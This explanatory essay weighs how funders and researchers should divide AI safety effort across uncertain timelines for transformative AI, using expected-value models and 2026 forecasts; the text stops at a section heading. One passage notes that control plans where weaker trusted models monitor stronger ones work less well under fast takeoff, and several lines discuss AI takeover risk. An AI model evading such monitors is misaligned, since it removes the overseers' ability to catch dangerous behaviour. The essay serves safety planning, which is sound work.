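# How to divide effort among AI safety research directions when timelines are uncertain

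## What is being allocated, and how uncertain the time is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially future systems far more capable than today's, from causing catastrophic harm. The foundations, governments and AI companies that fund it have to divide limited money and a limited number of skilled people among several kinds of work, without knowing how much time they have. A foundation with a fixed budget could pay for tests that a company can run on its next model in six months, or endow a doctoral programme whose first graduates will begin useful research in five or six years. Researchers face the same choice about their careers. The doctoral programme will have come too late if AI transforms the world in 2028, but if that happens in 2045, its graduates may be running the field and tests written for the models of 2027 will be long obsolete.

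The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In this field, "timelines" means how long that will take. The best way to state a timeline is as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible date. Short, medium and long timelines put the arrival around 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively, though many writers use different dates. After arrival comes takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would leave some time for further safety work, while a fast one would leave almost none.

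### The research directions

A research direction is a line of safety work with its own problem and methods. The main ones are:

- Safety training, which shapes a model's behaviour while the model learns, for instance by rewarding honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests.
- Evaluations, which measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or would mislead its operators.
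- Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers what it is computing and why.
- Supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors, often called scalable oversight, which looks for ways in which people can check work they could not have done themselves.
- Theory, which treats agents, goals and learning mathematically, in the hope of results that will hold for systems nobody has built yet.
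- Security, which guards models against theft and keeps them inside the computers where their developers mean them to run.

These directions differ in lead time, the time from starting research to its changing how AI systems are built or governed. They also differ in carry-over, the degree to which work aimed at one timeline scenario still helps in another. A portfolio is the whole set of directions that a funder or community pays for or staffs, judged together.

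### What a unit of work is worth

The standard way to compare two uses of the same money is to calculate an expected value. Take each date at which transformative AI might arrive. Multiply the probability of that date by the change that the work makes to the chance of a good outcome if AI arrives then, and multiply the result by the value of that good outcome. Then add up the results for all the dates. In symbols:

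V = Σₜ p(t) × Δ(t) × U(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t. Δ(t) is how much one unit of work, say a year of one researcher's time, changes the chance that things go well if it arrives in that year. U(t) is how much better a good outcome is than a bad one if it arrives then.

The entries below use invented numbers to illustrate the formula. They give Δ, in chances per million, for two projects that cost the same, assuming a good outcome is worth the same at every date.

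| Project | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for current models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A new theoretical field | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a funder gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The tests are then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and the new field is worth more, at 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0. If the funder moves fifteen points of probability to the earliest date, making the probabilities 45%, 35% and 20%, the tests are worth more, at 2.15 against 1.5 for the field.

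The product Δ(t) × U(t) is the leverage of the work in a scenario, meaning the expected effect of a given effort if that scenario occurs. In the table, the tests have a leverage of 4 for 2027 and 1 for 2035. People who agree entirely about when AI will arrive can still disagree about what to fund, because they assign different leverage to the same dates. Much of the argument that short timelines deserve extra weight is about leverage.

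Δ also depends on what everyone else is doing. A funder needs to know the marginal value of a direction, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour given what is already being spent. Most research problems show diminishing returns, so each unit of work adds less than the one before. If, for example, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work x that everyone completes before the deadline, the next unit adds an amount proportional to 1/x. A researcher who joins ten people working on a problem would then contribute ten times as much as one who joins a hundred.

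The calculation therefore has to include neglectedness, which is how little work a problem will receive from everyone else before the solution is needed. Neglectedness depends on the date. Work done now adds to the small amount that others can finish if the solution is needed by 2027, but to almost two decades of other people's effort if it is needed by 2045. Even when others will do little work, not every extra dollar is productive, because a small field may also have low absorptive capacity, the amount of extra money it can use well given its people and organisations. A foundation that triples the budget of a twenty-person field in a year may find nobody competent to hire.

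In this debate, hedging means giving a scenario more effort than its probability alone would justify, because we would be least prepared for it. The formula already allows for this, because a scenario with a modest p(t) and a high Δ(t) can deserve a large share of the budget.

### The forecasts of 2026

Nobody can measure Δ(t) directly, and most disputes over it rest on judgement. Forecasters have published numbers for p(t), but for different events. Several predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each defines differently. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, collected several forecasts and gave his own distribution. One he quoted is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI development runs away in that year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and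 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides slower forecasts, from a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting geopolitical events. The forecasting site Metaculus pools its users' predictions, and its question list for July 2026 had close to two thousand forecasters on each of the two questions that matter most here. The most recent estimate in the table is from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave it in October, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

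| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 | |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 |
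| Metaculus users | "First general AI system": a harder list, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 | |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in non-physical work | 2047 | 80% chance that it happens before 2100; the date assumes that it does |
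| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | The same |

An 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. "Misaligned" describes AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The last two rows make AGI look closer than the experts' forecasts imply. A forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until later. The definition is demanding, too. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on recent predictions, reports that it also caps the system's cost at five times a human's. Lee's main complaint is that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review of the field, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction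 a year later.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about whole occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the researchers' answers are unlikely to have come from one settled view of the future. This is a reason to put little trust in any single survey median, but it doesn't settle which of the two a planner should use.

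Ord chose his threshold because it marks the time by which plans need to have produced results. Its parts are vague and could be met at different times. AI might double the pace of science years before it could seize power, or the reverse. A more precise threshold, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, is easier to verify afterwards. But a planner using it would also need to forecast how long after that point safety research could still make a difference.

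### Forecasts that keep moving

Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, revised its timeline forecasts four times in 2026, and the revisions are as much evidence of the uncertainty as any single forecast. In January, its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts at December 2030 and his colleague Eli Lifland's at January 2035. According to the same post, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, then began moving later in early 2025. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 within nine months.

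AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier in April. It focuses on the Automated Coder, a milestone that comes before expert-level AI and is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, while their medians for expert-level AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main cause was faster growth in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which METR, an evaluation organisation, measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The forecasts are sensitive to the estimated growth rate. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project calculated that changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5, with Kokotajlo's other assumptions held fixed, moves his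 forecast for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028.

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added two other methods, the simplest of which derives a date from only a few inputs. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put that at 2×, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and supposed that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20×. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. If the present speed-up is instead 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the excess starts at 0.04 and needs almost nine doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030. With the original 2× and a doubling time of three and a half months, the figure closest to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest,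 the date is November 2027. All three methods in the update gave similar dates, which its authors found somewhat reassuring. But they also guessed at inputs for each method, and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards the views they already held.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, adjusted the model's output because he thought it was too confident. He gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving 20% for later dates. AI Futures Project also said in that update that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow AI down. The p(t) in the formula is not conditional on that assumption, so a funder who wants to use these figures has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last, which can only push the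 dates later.

The sharpest change of the year came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The new evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters said they had written in haste and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted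 that any error would overturn the conclusion. A funder should take such a large revision seriously but not treat it as settled, because it rests on one estimate, for one company, with a wide range.

Other people close to the companies also moved their estimates earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) recounts that Hassabis had spoken of five to ten years in December 2025 and of about 2030 in May. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. In late November Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

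Analysts disagree about whether forecasters who expected faster progress have earned more trust. In October, Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with eighteen months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd himself, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The comparison weakens the case for relying on the 2047 and 2050 medians. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* answered a month later with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It found that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the tasks AI completes reliably in it are much shorter. At an 80% success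 rate, the length of the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the METR trend would predict. The two findings are compatible, because systems can beat forecasts on tests with clear answers and still lag in ordinary research work, where their performance determines when AI research speeds up.

### Why disagreement calls for a broad distribution

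Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is to hold a broad distribution over dates. Part of his case is that many clever and well-informed forecasters disagree, and they come from different fields with different evidence and rules of thumb. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe they see more clearly than nearly all the forecasters outside it, and that those forecasters are wrong. Between equals, such a belief is right about half the time, so it cannot justify near-certainty.

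Ord also argues that each expert's own forecast is broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, but their three probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that simply averaging them would be a reasonable approach. Every timeline estimate that Epoch AI gathered that year had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

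Two things could make the disagreement look deeper than it is. First, forecasters who have different events in mind will give different dates even if they agree about everything, and averaging their answers produces a spread that doesn't describe any event. The table above is open to this problem, but the 2023 comparison isn't, because all three people answered the same question. Second, Ord's argument treats the experts as roughly equal, while records like the one Todd compiled suggest that some deserve more weight than others. A forecaster who has studied the evidence closely may reasonably defer to the rest only a little. Still, eighteen months of benchmark results are weak evidence of how much further AI has to go before it becomes transformative, which is where the forecasters differ most.

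Disagreement has, if anything, grown since March. Within six months, one group of specialists moved its forecast to 2027 and a large panel of experts gave 2050. Even at AI Futures Project, forecasters who share a model and most of their data have not converged. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was by then less than two and a half years away, and that his forecast and Lifland's had not moved closer together. One author replied that this was "somewhat concerning".

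Ord's distribution is broad but far from flat. It has an early peak and a long tail, with about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in the next five years. He warns officials against two ways of misusing such uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably will not do until the events are upon everyone and only the crudest responses remain.

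### What a single date leaves out

Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median of 2030 is no particular landmark on the curve. Told "four years", Ord observes, almost anyone would hear "between three and five". What Kokotajlo means is that there is a 10% chance within a year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than about twenty-five. To make this vivid Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term:

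| When AI at the level of top experts arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A funder who planned only for the most likely row would be wrong almost two-thirds of the time. A project that will produce results in early 2033 is worthless if the deadline is 2030, but it has a 37% chance of finishing in time on Kokotajlo's timelines, which are short by most standards. The same funder would also fail to prepare for the current term, which has a 28% chance of containing the deadline.

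Research is worth little until it is finished, and then perhaps a great deal, so its value at the median deadline can be far from its average value over all possible deadlines. In the earlier example with invented projects, both distributions have a median of 2035, and with a 2035 deadline the new theoretical field is worth twice as much as the tests. But under the second distribution the tests have the higher expected value, so a funder who knew only the median would choose the wrong project.

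Naming a year also does damage once that year has passed. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took the AI 2027 scenario for a firm prediction, and its authors and those around them may look discredited if nothing dramatic happens that year. He also suspects that some of the people arguing publicly over timelines don't actually disagree. Some say that AI could transform the world within a few years, a possibility that would matter enormously if it came true, while others reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, which compares only the probabilities. In terms of the formula, only the first group has multiplied p(t) by leverage, and both groups are right on Ord's own distribution.

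## The case for concentrating on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts much of Ord's argument for a broad distribution over dates. But in a reply to Ord's March essay, he argued that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. At these odds, short timelines would deserve a large share of the effort even if a year's work were equally useful in every scenario. Greenblatt thinks the work is more useful if AI arrives soon, which would justify giving short timelines a larger share of the effort than their probability alone would suggest.

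### Where the extra leverage might come from

Greenblatt favors concentrating on short timelines mainly because they are more neglected. If AI comes late, governments, universities and companies will have had time to notice the danger and act on it. Trevor Levin, who put numbers on Greenblatt's view in the newsletter Multiplier in 2026, adds that existing projects would also have had longer to pay off. A year of one researcher's work is therefore a larger share of the total effort if AI comes soon.

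The circumstances in which transformative AI arrives are also easier to predict if it arrives soon. Transformative AI in 2028 would probably come from one of today's leading companies, built with methods much like today's, under the current US president. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, allows that other companies could have overtaken the present leaders by 2035, and gives China and the United States about equal chances of being ahead by 2045. Many safety researchers now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so a company that needs a new safety method in 2028 may well adopt one of theirs. These researchers would lose much of that influence if a government took over AI development or the lead passed to China. The argument is stronger for technical research inside companies than for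 policy, because people who want new regulation may find the current US administration unreceptive and do better under a later one.

Greenblatt also considers short timelines riskier. One reason to agree is that takeoff would probably be faster if advanced AI arrived early. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if the stronger models improve too quickly for the weaker ones to keep up. Taylor and MacAskill see one serious consideration on the other side. Current systems learn a great deal about human values from being trained on human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

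Effort has the most leverage when the outcome is in real doubt, so higher risk does not always mean higher leverage. Suppose that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by 1.1. If success is 50% likely, the effort raises its probability by 2.4 percentage points. If success is already 90% likely, the same effort adds 0.8 points, and if it is only 5% likely, 0.5 points. An optimist who puts success at 90% on long timelines and 50% on short ones should therefore think that effort has about three times as much leverage on short timelines. A pessimist who puts success at 50% on long timelines and 5% on short ones should think that effort has about five times as much leverage on long timelines. People who agree that short timelines are more dangerous can thus disagree about where effort has more leverage, depending on how likely they think success is in each case.

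Greenblatt's remaining argument is that people think more clearly about a particular company's next few models than about an unknown system two decades away, and notice sooner when a plan will not work. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how large the benefit is. The same preference for the close and concrete could also lead a field to put too much effort into the near term.

### Doing the urgent work first

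A simpler argument doesn't depend on an estimate of risk. Work that would help only if advanced AI arrives early has to happen now, while work for a late arrival can wait. If AI does arrive late, researchers will have time to do that work and will know more about what they are dealing with.

Splitting effort evenly each year between early and late AI scenarios favours the late one overall, because researchers can keep working on it after the early date has passed. If 500 researchers believe that AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and they split their time evenly for the first decade, each scenario receives 2,500 researcher-years. If AI has not arrived by then, all 500 turn to the late scenario, which receives another 5,000 in the second decade. The two scenarios end up with equal effort only if everyone spends the whole first decade on the early one.

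Preparing for AI too early also seems to be a less serious mistake than preparing too late. A team that plans for 2028 can change its plans if AI still hasn't arrived by 2035, but if AI arrives in 2028, a team that planned for 2035 can't go back and prepare sooner.

All this assumes that work for a late arrival loses nothing by waiting, which is true of only some directions. Researchers can postpone a study of how some future kind of AI represents its goals, and the study may become easier once that kind of AI exists. But a doctoral programme founded in 2040 would come too late to help with AI that arrives in 2045, however much money it received. Taylor and MacAskill make the general point that some work for long timelines loses value if it is delayed. The argument for urgency is good advice about the order in which to do direct research, but it doesn't apply to work that has to grow or pass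 through many stages in sequence. A community that followed it every year would never start that work.

### Ord's earlier advice: grow first, research later

Ord examined the question of order in a 2014 paper on the timing of labour, written for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Greenblatt. His reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

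But he also described several kinds of work that gain from an early start. Changing a field's direction matters more before the field has gone far in the wrong one. People who are trained earlier have more years to use their training. Growth can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also considered what he called serial depth, the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper. If a solution requires a long chain of discoveries, adding researchers in the final years won't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this point. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

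Ord guessed that research on specific risks could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather than later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended emphasising growth and direction for a decade and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. He allowed for some early research because it would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect and give a new movement a shared focus.

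Ord's advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. Ord therefore assumed that most of the danger lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Anyone who, like Greenblatt, puts half the probability within five years faces far less nearsightedness and has far less time for growth to compound. Even on Ord's original timetable, the decade for growth ended in 2024. Ord's paper and Greenblatt's reply differ more on how much time is left than on how the timing of work affects its value.

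A reader of the paper soon raised the objection that became central to the case for concentrating on short timelines. AI might come in ten years or in fifty, with most safety research happening after the first twenty. If it comes in ten, today's researchers will have done a much larger share of the total. Another reader answered that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for those who follow, so the two effects should cancel out. Settling the disagreement requires a model of how the chance of success depends on the total amount of work.

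### How returns diminish when nobody knows the difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, starts from the derivation in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The paper assumes that a research problem remains unsolved until people have put a threshold of D units of work into it, and is then solved completely. Nobody knows D before the work is done.

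For a familiar task, such as proofreading a book, one can estimate D fairly well. For a problem nobody has solved before, even the order of magnitude may be unclear. A simple way to represent such ignorance is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and to treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that the problem has been solved by the time people have done z units of work is then:

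P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

This is the logarithmic relationship mentioned earlier. Differentiating it with respect to z gives the value of one more unit:

P′(z) = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that within this range each tenfold increase in the total work done raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. One extra researcher-year then raises that chance by about 145 in a million if the world will have done 1,000 researcher-years by the deadline, but by only about 14 in a million if it will have done 10,000.

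The z in this formula is the total at the deadline, not the amount done so far, which settles the dispute between Ord's readers. The second reader was right that a researcher who joins a small field today gains nothing from its present size if a large field will finish the work anyway, because someone else would have produced the early results later. But the first reader was right that the same year of work is worth more if the deadline is early, because the total will be smaller.

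### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used this result to compare two problems, S and L. S is AI safety if roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years (by 2035), and L is AI safety if it arrives in the following fifty years. Cotton-Barratt left out later arrivals because he thought current work would matter less to them.

His model of the direct value of work assumes that a unit of work done now has no effect on how much other people do. The value of a unit aimed at either problem is the probability of facing that problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it. That chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the work that the problem will have received by the deadline, and n measures how relevant work done today will turn out to be, which is how Ord's nearsightedness enters the calculation. Dividing the value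 for S by the value for L gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 means a unit of work does more good if aimed at early arrival. The last ratio has L in the numerator because each unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so someone who raises the amount done so far by 1% leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, and the date of the deadline drops out. What counts is how large a fraction one unit adds to the work done so far, h. That fraction is 1/h, so:

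v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

He then asked fellow researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the ratios.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range | Number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 8 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 | 5 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 | 5 |

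With the median values, the model of direct value gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, that there was a weak case for doing more work on early arrival, and that people working on late arrival should mainly aim to attract others.

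These inputs have little support. All the guesses came from one institute, and only those about probability were made after a discussion. In the model of direct value, multiplying the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. No one person necessarily made all the lowest or all the highest guesses, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's guesses with another's could reverse the conclusion.

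The comparison also depends on the form of the model. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work instead of its logarithm, marginal value would fall more slowly, and a tenfold difference in totals would change it by a factor of only about 3.2. The direct value of the two kinds of work would then be almost equal, with a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.05. Uncertainty about future effort also favours work on late arrival. Suppose the late total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 19,000 researcher-years. The average is 10,000, but under the logarithmic model an extra year of work is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 1,900, because it would do much more good if the total were only 1,000.

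As a check on the models, Cotton-Barratt asked whether people would naturally prepare too much or too little for AI arriving early. He thought a dislike of looking foolish would probably discourage them from preparing. Someone who works for twenty years on a scenario with a 1% chance will most likely not see it happen, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been close to zero. This argument is weaker in 2026, because many well-known figures at AI companies expect AGI within a few years, and a researcher who prepares for that is less likely to look foolish.

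### Rerunning the model with current forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought there was about an 18% chance that AI would come within twenty years, assuming it came within seventy. Several current forecasters would give a similar or higher probability to the next five years. The last column below replaces the old probability ratio with one from forecasts described earlier and keeps the other inputs at 1.5 and 10.

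| Forecaster | Meaning of "soon" | Probability of early arrival | Ratio, early to late | Direct value, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | By 2035 | 18% | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| Ord | Within five years | 20% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Greenblatt | By September 2028 | 25% | 0.33 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | By January 2029 | 28% | 0.39 | 5.8 |
| Greenblatt | By March 2031 | 50% | 1 | 15 |
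| Kokotajlo | By January 2033 | 63% | 1.7 | 26 |

Kokotajlo's two rows use his figures from March, and his dates have moved earlier since. The forecasters are predicting different events, so the rows show the size of the effect better than they rank the forecasters. In every row, "late" covers all later dates, including never, whereas the 2015 figure left out anything beyond seventy years.

Moving the boundary to five years also changes the guess that the late total of safety work would be ten times the early one, since that guess compared twenty years with as many as seventy. A rough new figure can be worked out from a Forethought note, which puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, the source of much of the field's money and staff, at 10% to 25% a year. If the accumulated total of safety work grew at those rates, the total by 2046 would be between 4 and 28 times the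 total by 2031, a range that includes the old figure of 10. With the relevance ratio still at 1.5, work on early arrival would have the higher direct value for anyone who put the probability of arrival within five years above about 14% at the slower growth rate, or about 2% at the faster one. Ord's 20% is above both thresholds, though at the slower rate his result falls from 3.8 to 1.6. The calculation leaves out research by AI systems themselves, which could make the late total far larger.

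Present work is also probably more relevant if arrival is early. Work on systems two years away is much less likely to miss its target than work on systems twenty years away, so a ratio of 1.5 looks low for much technical research. Ord's guess that early research may lose nine-tenths of its value would suggest a ratio closer to ten. But part of that loss reflects the chance that others would do the work anyway, which the totals already include, so a funder who used both figures in full would count it twice. Slow projects need the opposite correction. A research programme that needs six years to produce anything is irrelevant to an arrival in five, so its ratio is zero.

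The growth model changes more than any of these. In 2015 the researchers thought that about three times as much work had gone into late arrival as into early. If that were still true, Greenblatt's even odds by 2031 would give a result of 3 in favour of early arrival. But Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety now lean strongly towards short timelines. If past work has been equal, the result is the ratio of the probabilities, which is 1 for Greenblatt and 0.25 for Ord. Nobody seems to have repeated Cotton-Barratt's survey with current definitions, so the split of past work is no better than a guess. The case for concentrating on early arrival is stronger for direct research than it was in 2015 and no longer depends on holding extreme timelines, but it may well be weaker for work whose main product is more researchers.

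### Putting numbers on leverage

In his post in Multiplier, Levin estimates leverage directly instead of building it up from neglectedness and relevance. He also argues that planners should forecast a different event, namely when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of those decisions will come years after AI has automated its own development, so Greenblatt's distribution for them is later than his distribution for AI capabilities. Levin multiplies the later distribution by his guesses about leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

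| Period | Share of important decisions, per Greenblatt | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies the result to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. Without the weights for leverage, they give up 15 points of influence by studying and gain 40% of 45 points, which is 18, so the degree is barely worthwhile. With the weights, they give up 44 points and gain 40% of 43, or about 17, so they would do better to start work immediately.

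The argument depends entirely on the leverage figures, which Levin says could be completely wrong. He adapted them crudely from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal survey that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. If the figures are 1.5 and two-thirds instead of 3 and one-third, the share for the years before 2029 drops to 24%, below the 28% for the years after 2036. Even with Levin's own weights, more than half the total falls in 2029 or later. He is also not sure that the safety field's current allocation is far from what the figures imply, so he is not clearly calling for a large shift.

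### When there is too little time to matter

Short timelines might leave too little time for any effort to change the outcome. The logarithmic model doesn't cover this case. In the model, less total work always makes the next unit more valuable, but this applies only once the total has passed x, the lowest plausible difficulty. If making AI safe needs at least 10,000 researcher-years and an early arrival allows only 5,000, another researcher-year adds nothing to the chance of success in that scenario, however neglected the scenario is.

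In an example from the Global Priorities Project, such a floor arises when a task combines a discovery of unknown difficulty with a large, known amount of routine work. In AI safety, the routine work might consist of testing a method on many models, building it into a company's systems and training staff to use it. Someone who believes in a high floor should put less weight on the earliest dates and more on those by which the field might just reach it. Someone who thinks that partial measures help, such as better security or monitoring that catches some dangerous behaviour, has less reason to believe in a floor, because each measure reduces the risk somewhat.

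The floor also depends on who is doing the work. An experienced researcher at an AI company can change how the company tests its next model within months, while a student who enters the field this year may not have finished training by 2028. Money is also slow to put to use. Taylor and MacAskill expect the field to be rich if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, because many of its supporters hold investments in AI companies, but they doubt that the field could spend most of that money in time. New organisations take time to set up, and projects able to absorb tens of billions of dollars before the deadline would be hard to find.

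They therefore give researchers and funders different advice. People who already know the field and can start direct work on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most leverage on short timelines, even though they think the future would be worth somewhat more if AI arrived around 2035. They suggest that funders working on the same risk concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035, because there will have been time to build organisations that can use their money.

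## The case for work that pays off on longer timelines

Taylor and MacAskill point funders towards 2035 partly because money is hard to spend quickly, but also because they think success is worth more if AI arrives later. In their Forethought note of January 2026, they estimate that it is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. Arguments for prioritising short timelines usually treat the value of success, U(t) in the expected-value formula, as constant and compare only Δ(t), how far the same effort would reduce the risk in each scenario. If the estimate is right, someone who could reduce the risk equally in both scenarios, and thought them equally likely, should focus on the later one. Ord argues that the chance of an early deadline reduces a slow project's value less than people tend to assume. Some pessimists go further and say that short timelines leave so little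 hope that effort should go elsewhere.

### Two kinds of impact

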